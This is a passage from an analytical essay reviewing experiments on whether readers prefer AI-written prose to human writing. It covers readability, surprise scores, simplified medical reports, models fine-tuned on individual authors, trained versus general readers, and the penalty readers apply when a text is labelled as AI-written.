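Finally, the readers are seldom a cross-section of the public. Sears and Weisberg recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Lawrence's were fans of fantasy novels, and people who take a newspaper quiz about AI probably already have opinions about it. Self-selection could push the result either way, because the quiz attracts both enthusiasts and people who want to prove they can spot AI writing. The type of reader can reverse the result, as it did in *Readers Prefer Outputs*. An overall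 result of 54% might therefore mean that most people slightly prefer AI prose, or that a large group likes it and a smaller group strongly dislikes it.

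## Whether ease of reading explains the preference

In blind comparisons, readers have often both preferred the AI text and found it easier to read. Researchers often infer from these two findings that the ease caused the preference, but the findings alone don't show this. Porter and Machery, for example, suggested that people liked GPT-3.5's poems because they were easier to understand than poems by Chaucer or Eliot. That may be right, but the poems also differed in mood, subject and vocabulary, and the experiment didn't vary ease while keeping the rest the same.

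The claim about ease has fairly good support. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants read a human text and an AI text side by side and chose the human one as easier to read only about 30% of the time. Ease is also linked to the surprise score. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared several measures of text difficulty with people's eye movements, and the average surprise of the words tended to account for reading ease best.

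### Summaries of the same research

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared AI and human summaries of the same scientific papers, so the subject matter was at least roughly constant. The journal *PNAS* asks authors for a short statement of why their work matters, in language that scientists from other fields can follow. Markowitz had GPT-4 write these statements for 800 papers, using their abstracts and the journal's instructions. Common words made up 75.5% of GPT-4's statements and 69.8% of the scientists'.

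In a first experiment, 274 people each read three statements, from either source at random, and rated the scientist they took to be the author. A second experiment used 250 people and 20 pairs of statements instead of five. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Rating of the scientist | First experiment, AI text | First experiment, human text | Second experiment, AI text | Second experiment, human text |
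| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |

In the second experiment, the loss in perceived intelligence was statistically significant, but the gains in credibility and trust no longer were. Readers still found the AI statements much clearer, by 1.09 points compared with 1.47 in the first experiment. If credibility rose in proportion to clarity, the AI's lead in credibility should have shrunk from 0.25 to about 0.19, but it shrank to 0.08. Chance could explain the difference, but the result does little to suggest a reliable link between clarity and credibility. The participants never said which statement they liked better, although Markowitz writes that people preferred the simple versions.

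The evidence on understanding is stronger. People summarised the research more accurately in their own words after reading the AI statements, although they did not do significantly better on a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o and GPT-4 graded the summaries, and GPT-4 had also written the AI statements, so the graders may have favoured summaries that echoed its wording.

These experiments can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of AI authorship, because Markowitz chose the pairs with the largest gaps in common words, and the AI statement was always the simpler one. A study of headlines avoids this problem because it doesn't compare human and AI authors. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) reports that readers preferred simpler headlines across more than 30,000 field experiments with The Washington Post and Upworthy. In a follow-up, members of the public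 skipped complex headlines and focused more on simple ones. Professional writers, including journalists, did not show this pattern.

This is good evidence that simple wording attracts ordinary readers. But people choose among many headlines, whereas someone in a blind comparison has to read both texts. Ease of reading may therefore have more influence on what people start reading than on what they enjoy.

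Readability may have less influence on professionals judging work in their own field. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who didn't know the source thought AI abstracts were closer to ready for submission than human ones. Their edits depended on their experience as writers rather than on how readable the abstract was.

### Medical reports

Patients have a practical reason to want a text they can understand. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) asked 314 patients in Milan to compare radiologists' reports with ChatGPT-4's 50-word versions, without saying which was which. The ten pairs covered findings from normal to highly suspicious. The patients preferred the AI version in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations.

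Patients also rated both reports from 1 to 5 for simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy, so their ratings can be compared with their choices. The odds ratios below compare a rating of 4 with a rating of 1, adjusted for the other ratings and education. A ratio below 1 means that patients who gave the higher rating were less likely to choose the AI version.

| Quality | Rating of the radiologist's report | Rating of the AI report |
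| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.45 | 1.87 |
| Empathy | 0.58 | 1.63 |

Suppose that patients who found the radiologist's report incomprehensible chose the AI version 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1). An odds ratio of 0.45 lowers the odds to 1.35 to 1, or 57%, for patients who gave the radiologist's report a 4. So the preference for the AI version was much weaker when the radiologist's report was clear, as we would expect if ease of reading causes it. The simplicity of the AI report made no detectable difference, and the effect of its empathy was borderline.

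The preference may also partly cause the ratings. Someone who likes a report for any reason will probably rate it generously for clarity, which would exaggerate the link. The preference for AI also tended to rise with education, though not significantly, which is puzzling because people with less schooling should gain most from plain wording.

Another reason ChatGPT-4's reports were preferred is that they were written for patients, while radiologists normally write for other doctors. Twenty physicians who knew the source of each report preferred the radiologist's version for themselves 74% of the time, but judged the AI version better for patients 81% of the time.

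The comparison was fairer to the human writers in a German study of older people at risk of falling. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026), two physicians simplified 32 clinic reports each, while Gemma 3, an open model from Google, simplified all 64. A sports scientist, a geriatrician and older adults without medical training then rated the results without knowing which were the model's.

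| Rater | Physicians' versions, out of 20 | AI versions, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient representatives | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| Sports scientist | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Geriatrician | 14.5 | 13.9 |

The geriatrician's ratings did not differ significantly between the two sources. Both experts found the physicians' versions more complete. These were much longer, averaging about 2,500 characters compared with 1,500. But length doesn't seem to explain the patients' preference. Their score for a physician's version fell by only about 0.04 points per extra 100 characters, so the 1,000-character difference would account for roughly 0.4 of the 2.3-point gap in scores.

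Missing content is harder to rule out as an explanation. Reimann and colleagues reviewed 48 AI versions that at least one expert had found less complete, and found that three lacked something crucial, such as a hospital referral. Patients can't notice that a recommendation is missing if they never knew about it. An AI version may therefore be easier to read partly because it has less to explain, while a specialist who knows what is missing will rate it lower. The model also had detailed instructions and four worked examples, while the physicians had only a blank template.

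### What 101 readers wanted from stories

Marco and colleagues tried to identify what individual readers value in fiction. They combined five datasets, together covering 1,471 short texts and 101 readers. One of these, HANNA, has ten crowdworkers' ratings of 1,056 stories, and the table describes the other four. In the first dataset in the table, some of the business students saw true authorship labels and others saw every synopsis labelled as AI writing, so the 57.6% is not a purely blind result.

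| Texts | Human and AI texts | Readers | AI text preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film synopses of about 80 words | 61 and 61 | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Comic stories about a duel with a pterodactyl | 5 and 60 | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron or GPT-4 | 60 and 120 | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
| Stories from *The New Yorker* or three AI models | 12 and 36 | 7 literary experts | 2.2% |

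Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, coherence between neighbouring sentences, emotional tone and predictability. In their theory, each reader gives every feature a weight and prefers the text with the higher total:

reader's score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₁₇ × feature 17

For each reader, the researchers trained a separate random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each forest used the differences between two texts' features to predict which one the reader would prefer. A feature's weight measured how much that feature helped the prediction. The forests predicted new choices better than a method based on a simple weighted sum, so one feature's appeal probably depends on the others.

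When a computer sorted readers into two groups using only the weight each reader gave to different features of the writing, most lay readers fell into one group and most experts into the other, while the writing students were split between them. The lay group gave the most weight to sentence structure, variety of vocabulary and readability, and the expert group to range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes in emotional tone.

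The lay readers, who were business students, tended to prefer the AI synopses even though these had longer sentences than the human ones (28 words compared with 25) and more complex grammar. The AI synopses were easier to read only by a formula that counts words of three or more syllables. The model was small and had learned from example synopses, with no training on ratings, so if ease of reading did help, imitation alone was enough to produce it. The students slightly favored the human synopses for creativity, although they favored the AI ones on most other qualities. This fits the prediction that ease matters less when readers want something original.

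The weights are weaker evidence of what causes a preference than they may appear. They measure how well a feature predicts a reader's choice, not whether the reader wants more or less of it. They also depend on which texts a reader saw, and lay readers and experts saw different ones. GPT-4's synopses were much more positive in tone than Pron's (0.78 compared with 0.05), so tone is a good clue to who wrote a synopsis. A critic who preferred Pron's synopses for their ideas would therefore seem to care about tone.

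Predictability had similar importance for both groups, but the measure is a poor substitute for the surprise score. It adds up the log probabilities of the words instead of averaging them, so it depends heavily on the length of the text. The published values are also positive, which a sum of log probabilities can't be, so it is unclear whether higher values mean more or less predictable text. Marco and colleagues note that their data can't establish causes, and call for experiments that change one feature at a time.

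### Surprise scores of admired books

Several studies have compared the surprise scores of whole novels with their reputation. *Perplexing Canon* (Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The researchers trained a scoring model only on news articles, so that it would not have already seen the books. The surprise scores, converted from average perplexity, were about 4.16 for bestsellers, 4.22 for novels outside the canon, 4.29 for books in the running for major prizes, and 4.44 for those in anthologies, on syllabuses or in a classics series. Canonical novels also scored higher than the rest with two versions of GPT-2.

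Novels with higher surprise scores were less popular. They had fewer ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers review books, and fewer libraries held them. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) likewise found below-average scores in bestsellers and in novels with high Goodreads ratings, and the highest scores in canonical books and those by Nobel laureates. Institutions that confer prestige thus seem to favour less predictable prose than the general public does.

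The pattern fits the typicality explanation, but the correlations with popularity are modest, at −0.23 for the number of Goodreads ratings and −0.31 for library holdings. Publishers also promote some kinds of book more than others, and people on Goodreads know who the author is. Surprising prose may divide readers more than it puts them off. Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025), in *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization*, found that ratings varied more for less predictable novels, especially in the canon, where the correlation was 0.26. An average rating doesn't show this spread, because a novel that gets five stars from half its readers and one star from the other half has the same average as a novel that everyone gives three.

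Experts don't reward surprise for its own sake either. A random wrong word raises a passage's surprise score as much as an inspired one. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) compares 20 literary passages with degraded versions of them, and in a few pairs the degraded version was more surprising. In all 20 pairs, though, the original's surprise fell more once the model had the context. On this account, a good unusual word is hard to predict in general but makes sense in its context. The result is suggestive, but degrading a passage may weaken its fit with the context almost by definition.

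Fame can also distort a text's perplexity score. In *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs* (2024), classical Chinese poems labeled "good" had high perplexity, but very famous texts had low perplexity, probably because the model had been trained on them. A famous poem's low score therefore doesn't mean that someone new to it would find it easy. Among scientific papers, where fame should matter less, *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* found higher perplexity in those that won awards.

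### Errors, themes, tone and apparent nonsense

Readers might also prefer AI texts because they have fewer errors. In amateur writing, this is hard to separate from ease of reading, since a botched sentence is also slow to read. Fewer errors is a less convincing explanation of the Times quiz, where the human passages included published work by celebrated novelists.

Some AI stories state their theme outright. If a story about a lighthouse ends by explaining what the lighthouse stood for, the reader doesn't have to work it out. That makes the story easier to understand, but the surprise score may not reflect this, because the explanation needn't be any more predictable word by word than the rest of the story. Researchers could test whether such explanations contribute to the preference by deleting them and leaving everything else unchanged.

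Positive tone, which has little to do with ease of reading, may win over some readers, but it probably doesn't explain the preference in general. The AI synopses that the business students preferred were more positive than the human ones (0.56 compared with 0.22), and patients in Reimann and colleagues' study also found the AI versions more positive. Good news can't be the whole explanation for medical reports, though, because patients in Magni and colleagues' study preferred the AI version nearly as often for the most suspicious findings (62%) as for normal ones (65%). Literary experts mostly rejected GPT-4's synopses despite their cheerful tone.

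Finally, readers may mistake difficulty for incoherence and conclude that a machine wrote the text. Markowitz's participants were more inclined to think a person had written the simpler statements, which came from GPT-4. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, people also tended to take the more readable text for the human one. Ease would then help AI text with readers who dislike AI writing by leading them to think a person wrote it, rather than through the pleasant feeling that fluency theory describes.

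Readers' impression of coherence seems to matter for enjoyment. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), people rated detective stories more enjoyable when they also found them coherent, but enjoyment was not significantly related to the computed scores for coherence or surprise. They enjoyed real Poirot and Sherlock Holmes stories much more than AI ones, so people don't always enjoy AI stories more.

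### How to separate ease from authorship

A better experiment would vary ease of reading and authorship independently. Researchers could start with 60 detailed outlines that fix the events, the mood, the length and whether the story states its theme. For each outline, a professional writer and a model would each write a plain version and a demanding one, and an editor would correct the errors in all four. The researchers would use reading times and comprehension questions to confirm that the demanding versions were harder to read. Each reader would see only one version of a story, without a label, and would rate it before guessing who wrote it.

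The table gives five possible results as made-up average ratings out of 7.

| Possible result | Plain AI | Demanding AI | Plain human | Demanding human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only ease matters | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Only authorship matters | 5.2 | 4.8 + 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Both matter | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Difficulty pays off only in human work | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Neither matters | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

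If only ease matters, the typicality explanation gains strong support, and researchers can estimate how much of the usual preference ease accounts for. Suppose ordinary AI and human stories differ in ease by half as much as the plain and demanding versions do. Ease would then give the AI a lead of 0.2 points, so if its usual lead is 0.3, the remaining 0.1 must have another cause.

If only authorship matters, the demanding AI version also scores 5.2, 0.4 above the human versions' 4.8. Readers would then be responding to something in the AI's writing other than ease, so ease wouldn't explain the preference. If both matter, ease is one cause among several. The fourth result would suggest that people make difficulty rewarding in a way that models don't, so simplifying human work would remove some of what readers like about it. If neither matters, the usual preference probably comes from something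 the experiment held constant, such as tone, errors or the choice of events.

A plain version of a literary passage may not have quite the same content as a demanding one, which weakens this design. Researchers could avoid this problem by changing the reader's experience instead of the text. Half the readers would first read several pieces in the same style as a test story, and then everyone would read that story. If the practised readers read it faster and liked it more, the wording could not explain the difference. Too much practice might bore them, so researchers would also have to vary the amount.

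## Trained readers, and models trained on a single author

If ordinary readers like AI prose because it is typical, they should like it less when a model writes in a more individual way. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, first posted by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon in October 2025, comes close to testing this. The experiment compared human writers with ordinary AI models, and then with a model trained further on the complete works of one author at a time.

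### Imitating 50 authors

The human writers were 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). They imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. For each piece, a writer received 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, then wrote up to 450 words with the passage's content in the author's style. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per piece. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts.

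In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 excerpts from the same instructions. For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the test passage out of the training data. Each of the 30 models then wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human imitations of that author.

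The 28 writers were also the trained readers, but they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. No reader was told which excerpts came from a model. In the quality task, readers saw two excerpts and chose the better written one. In the style task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged every pair on each task, for a total of 10,920 judgements.

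| Condition and task | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: AI chosen | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompting, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. The analysis counts every judgement twice, once as a win or loss for the AI excerpt and once for the human one, and divides the first odds by the second. The two are mirror images, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds. To get back to a percentage, take the square root first:

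share won by the AI = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For the trained readers' 1.87, the square root is 1.37, and 1.37/2.37 is 58%. Someone who read 1.87 as ordinary odds, like the 1.17 for the Times quiz, would get 65%. (The percentages for prompting are approximate, because those odds ratios average over three models.)

Chakrabarty and Dhillon count majority votes instead in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). The majority of trained readers preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs and the AI text in 62.2% of fine-tuned pairs. Majority voting enlarges a lead. If three readers each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, at least two of them will choose it about 82% of the time.

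### How far readers agreed

The study measures agreement among readers with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Trained readers agreed with each other about the quality of prompted excerpts more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. Kappa is 0 when readers agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, two trained readers agreed on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on 54%. General readers tended to prefer the AI excerpts overall, but they hardly agreed about which pairs had the better AI excerpt.

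After fine-tuning, agreement on quality (kappa) rose to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among general readers. The trained readers therefore mostly agreed on which pairs the AI had won and which it had lost, though their 58% figure doesn't show this.

This consensus also makes the 58% less certain than it looks. It comes from 270 judgements of 90 pairs, and three readers who nearly always agree about a pair tell us little more than one reader would. The published confidence interval, which corresponds to a range of about 52% to 63%, allows for differences between readers but not for their shared opinions of particular pairs. A rough correction widens the range to between 49% and 67%. The rise from 27% to 58% is far too large to be chance, so fine-tuning clearly ended the trained readers' aversion to AI prose, but it is less clear whether they came to prefer it.

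The evidence for the general readers' preference is stronger. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers preferred the quality of the fine-tuned model's excerpt more than half the time. This result combines both groups' judgements, but general readers made seven eighths of them.

### Detectable prose and clichés

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon suspected that trained readers were reacting to signs of AI writing. They ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be machine-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. With prompting, the odds that a trained reader chose an excerpt for quality were about 7.5 times higher at the bottom of Pangram's scale than at the top. General readers did not penalise detectable text.

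This result mostly repeats the first row of the table, so it adds little evidence about what trained readers dislike. Pangram scored nearly all the human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI excerpts close to 1, so its score is practically a label for who wrote the text. The 7.5 is therefore almost the same as 7.7, the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.13. Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 AI excerpts from the fine-tuned models, so its score could predict little there.

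Counting clichés is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés in each excerpt, two of the researchers checked the lists separately, and only phrases that both accepted counted. The share of an excerpt's words that belonged to clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices. Three features of style together accounted for 25.4%. Clichés are extremely typical phrases, so trained readers apparently do mark typical phrasing down, but about three quarters of the link remains unexplained.

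The written reasons suggest that trained readers may dislike AI prose for being overwrought as much as for being bland. In one passage imitating the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man comes out to his family by email and feels let down by their mild replies. Prompted GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version. Two objected to the simile, and one complained that the ending explained what the passage had already made plain. A strained simile is hardly the most probable way to describe a few weeks, so prompted models evidently have mannerisms of their own.

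### What one author's books teach a model

When a model is fine-tuned on a single author, the training texts share that author's habits. Díaz's mix of Spanish, slang and bookish asides, for example, recurs throughout his books, so a model can learn it, unlike a slip that appears only once. Fine-tuning on one author can therefore separate habits from accidents, which a low temperature can't do. Editors will also have removed most of the errors before publication.

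The result supports the first premise of the typicality argument, that models keep what their training texts share. The researchers trained the model by ordinary imitation and sampled at a temperature of 1. The prose became distinctive because the training examples shared distinctive habits.

General readers chose the AI for quality 57% of the time, and this rose to 70% when its prose became more individual. That fits poorly with the third premise, that people tend to like what is typical. General readers are the important group here because the premise allows for dissenting experts. For the same 30 authors, the AI's share for quality rose by a median of 13.4 percentage points, with increases for 24 of them, so a change in the set of authors does not explain the rise. Readers who simply wanted the average should have chosen the AI less often as its prose became more individual. The figures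 fit better with a taste for a distinct voice without lapses.

In an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, the fine-tuned model wrote that the sight of a wild berry is "an admonishment not to pick it". A general reader quoted by Chakrabarty and Dhillon called the sentence a beautiful image and preferred the excerpt. Other general readers wanted something plainer. The fine-tuned version of the Tulathimutte passage is full of internet slang. All three trained readers preferred it, two of them because of its narrative voice, but a general reader had to reread it and chose the simpler human text.

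Typicality would explain the result of the style task if the fine-tuned model writes the most typical Díaz, much as an averaged face is a typical face. Readers in that task had the original in front of them. In the quality task they saw two excerpts without the original, so only a reader who recognised the style could have found an excerpt typical of its author.

A better reply is that prose in an individual style can still be easy to read. Nobody measured the excerpts' surprise scores or reading times, and Pangram's verdict shows only that the fine-tuned prose is unlike an assistant's. The researchers fine-tuned on the books of 30 living authors, which may also have made the prose easier to read. William Faulkner, Virginia Woolf and David Foster Wallace were among the 50 authors but not among those 30. One general reader of a Wallace imitation asked why its sentences were "so unbearably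 long", and a model trained on Wallace's complete works would presumably write more long sentences.

### A distinct voice, or just not ChatGPT's

Fine-tuning taught the model an author's habits and also removed the habits of an assistant. Either change could have won readers over, and the experiment has no condition that separates them. A model fine-tuned on all 30 authors together, with no names attached, would help separate them. If readers liked its prose as much as that of the single-author models, an individual author's style would have little to do with the improvement.

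The amount of text by an author made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the AI, which is some evidence that the gain came from unlearning an assistant's manner rather than learning a voice. The researchers had two books by Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. More books might be expected to help a model learn a voice, whereas a few hundred pages of almost any good prose might be enough to unlearn the manner. But two books may also be enough to learn a voice, and Murakami's model was trained on its text once, while most of the others were trained on theirs three times.

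The AI excerpts lacked lapses partly because the researchers had GPT-4o correct their grammar, spelling, awkward constructions and breaks in logic before anyone judged them. Fine-tuning had sometimes produced ungrammatical or inconsistent text. A fairer test would edit both sets of excerpts in the same way, but the human excerpts seem to have had no such help. The human imitation of Tulathimutte reached its readers with "fantasizing" misspelled.

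The human writers were also at a disadvantage because they were imitating someone else's style. Habits that might be assets in their own stories counted as mistakes. They had 20 extracts to work from, while fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt. The model's training had also included turning summaries into passages thousands of times. The study shows that a model trained on Díaz can beat an MFA student's imitation of Díaz, but it did not compare the model's output with the student's own best work.

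Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says that creative writing students preferred AI imitations "to the writers themselves", but the quality task did not include original passages by Díaz or the other imitated writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that the originals were left out because readers might have recognised them or found them online.

A 450-word excerpt can establish a voice but doesn't have to sustain it. A mannerism that charms a reader on the first page may be tiresome by the fiftieth, and a novelist knows when to drop it. The summaries also supplied the events, so neither side had to invent them.

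The models in the study date from 2024, and prompted models may since have lost some of the mannerisms that trained readers objected to. The Times quiz used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 without author-specific training, and its readers split almost evenly, slightly favoring the AI. But they were a general audience, so the quiz doesn't show whether trained readers still reject prompted prose. The AI's share was no larger than the 57% that the 2024 models got from general readers, although the quiz compared the AI with published authors instead of imitators.

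Most people who read AI prose are reading the output of an ordinary assistant, not of a model trained on one novelist. This could change, because training and running such a model cost a median of $81 per author. Dhillon says in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that copying a writer's voice with AI is "no longer rare or expensive". For now, the fine-tuning result is better evidence of what readers can like than of why they like the assistants they use now.

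### Japanese stories with four endings

Other studies of prompted models also find that experts and general readers disagree. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues based a test of creative writing on a standard psychological test of creativity. The later study of fine-tuning cites their work as evidence that prompting alone could not match professional writers. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024), people and models wrote short stories around three cue words. Non-experts found the models' stories more creative, but experts' ratings generally agreed with automatic measures, on which the models scored lower than average human writers for novelty, surprise and diversity.

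*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), a study of Japanese fiction, found much less of an aversion. Asano and Bastos recruited 60 readers from creative writing and related fields and kept 58 after removing invalid responses. Only 62% of them reported a relevant qualification or active involvement in writing or literature. They read the openings of 25 stories by professional and amateur writers and ranked four endings for each without knowing how any ending was produced. First place earned 10 points, second 7, third 4 and last 1, so a kind of ending that did no better or worse than the others would total 137.5 points per reader.

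| Ending | Average total per reader |
| --- | --- |
| Written jointly by a person and GPT-4 | 145.0 |
| The author's original | 139.6 |
| GPT-4 with detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| GPT-4 with only the opening | 130.7 |

The best and worst totals are 14.3 points apart, which over 25 stories is 0.57 points per story, or about a fifth of a place in the ranking. Only this difference was clearly significant. The originals did not reliably beat GPT-4 with detailed instructions, whereas the American trained readers had chosen human text nearly three times as often as prompted AI text.

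Several things could explain the contrast. GPT-4 was continuing a story in which a person had already set the voice, the characters and the situation. Some of the original endings came from early in a longer work and seemed to skip over events. The readers' training also varied more than the MFA group's.

The endings differed more in how much they divided readers. The originals drew some of the highest totals and some of the lowest, while the joint endings seldom scored very high or very low. As with the Goodreads ratings of novels, averages don't show this. In group discussions with seven of the readers, participants described the joint endings as polished and safe but short on originality.

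So a distinct voice can lose as many readers as it wins. The fine-tuning experiment used authors whom publishers, prize juries and the public had already picked out from thousands of others. Readers may like distinct voices that have passed such a selection and be divided about the rest, so a model trained on a little-known writer with equally strong habits might do much worse than the models in that experiment.

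### Greater skill or a learned taste

With prompted models, trained readers chose the AI text for quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%. One interpretation is that training makes people better at reading, and that the prompted excerpts had real faults that the general readers missed. The trained readers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, and often picked out the same phrase independently. They also gave longer reasons, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted the text more. General readers tended to say that an excerpt flowed well or was easier to follow.

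The other interpretation is that creative writing programmes teach a particular taste. According to the literary critic Mark McGurl, whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite, the programmes' slogan was "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. The trained readers' comments sometimes apply these rules directly. One reader justified a choice with the comment "The Original and Excerpt 1 show, whereas Excerpt 2 tells". People who have learned the same rules will agree with one another whether or not the rules are good, so a high kappa doesn't show which interpretation is right.

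Some of the disagreement is about taste. The general reader who complained about the Wallace imitation had noticed its most characteristic feature and disliked it. The instructions may also have widened the gap. The researchers asked all readers to consider coherence, effectiveness and fluency, which they defined as "natural and smooth writing", and did not mention voice or originality. General readers who rewarded smoothness were therefore following the instructions.

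Trained readers value ease of reading too. After learning that they had preferred some AI excerpts, one of the writers admitted they had looked "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. People may not accurately report their earlier reasons just after an unwelcome surprise, but the remark is a reason not to treat trained and untrained readers as opposites.

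The effect of fine-tuning fits both interpretations. If trained readers are more skilled, they stopped objecting because the faults were gone. If they have a learned taste, they stopped because the model had been trained on the kind of book their programmes taught them to admire. At least nine of the 30 authors, including Díaz, Jhumpa Lahiri and George Saunders, have degrees from such programmes.

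Familiarity with AI prose may matter as much as literary training. All the trained readers had taught writing to undergraduates, so they may well have seen a lot of ChatGPT's work in student essays. Experience with AI helped Sears and Weisberg's readers to spot the human stories, but familiarity with fiction did not. Trained readers might have marked down the prompted excerpts because they recognised them as AI writing, and stopped doing so when fine-tuning removed the signs. The researchers did not ask readers to guess who had written each excerpt, so the data can't rule this out.

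To separate these possibilities, researchers could plant contradictions and misused words in human stories and ask readers to find them. Skilled readers should find more of them, whatever their taste. Researchers could also recruit experts from other traditions, such as editors of romance novels or critics who trained in another country. These experts should mostly agree with the MFA readers if those readers were detecting real faults, and often disagree if they were applying their programmes' rules. A third experiment could test students before and after a writing course, with a comparison group who read the same amount of AI prose but took no course, to measure how much of the aversion comes from the training.

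## What changes when readers know the author or meet many AI texts

Blind comparisons hide who wrote a text, but readers often know or can guess. A novel has a name on its cover, and someone who has read a lot of AI prose may suspect a machine wrote a text even if nobody says so. This knowledge or suspicion can affect how much readers enjoy the text. It can also affect how much they value it as somebody's work, in the way a parent treasures a child's poem without thinking it well written. Whether they choose the text, by paying for it, finishing it or coming back for more, is separate from both.

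### The same words with a different label

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In all but one, ChatGPT wrote the poems or stories, and the researchers told some readers that the author was an AI and others that it was a person. Readers rated the same text 6.2% lower on average when it was labeled as AI-written, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

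*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the many ways the researchers tried to remove this penalty. They switched between first and third person, between poetry and prose, and between human characters and aliens, animals or robots. They asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge its coherence and logic. They also had people read about AI's impressive abilities beforehand, and gave the AI a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. For example, it was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next.

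Calling a story a collaboration between a person and an AI didn't help its ratings either. In the last experiment, Raj and colleagues used five stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without help from AI. Their appeal ratings fell by 0.393 points when readers thought an AI had written them, and by 0.390 when readers thought a person had used an AI.

The penalty is about as large as the advantage ChatGPT's stories had in *Bot or not*, where they scored 6% higher for quality. The table combines the two percentages, starting from a made-up rating of 5 for a human story with a human label.

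| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human story | 5.00 | 4.69 |
| AI story | 5.30 | 4.97 |

With true labels, AI and human stories are practically level. An AI story that passes for human does best, and The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that such stories did get the highest ratings in Sears and Weisberg's experiment. The table is only a rough guide, because the label may have affected Sears and Weisberg's readers more or less than it affected Raj's. The 6% for the text is the less certain of the two figures because it comes from six stories.

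Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured both effects in one experiment. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these, and 556 people and 13 AI models judged which version better matched the named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet.

| Labels | People who chose the AI version | Models that chose the AI version |
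| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, so the label shifted them by about 7 points in either direction. This is again similar to the AI text's lead without labels, which was about 5 points over an even split. Part of the label effect may be due to fame, because the human label named Queneau.

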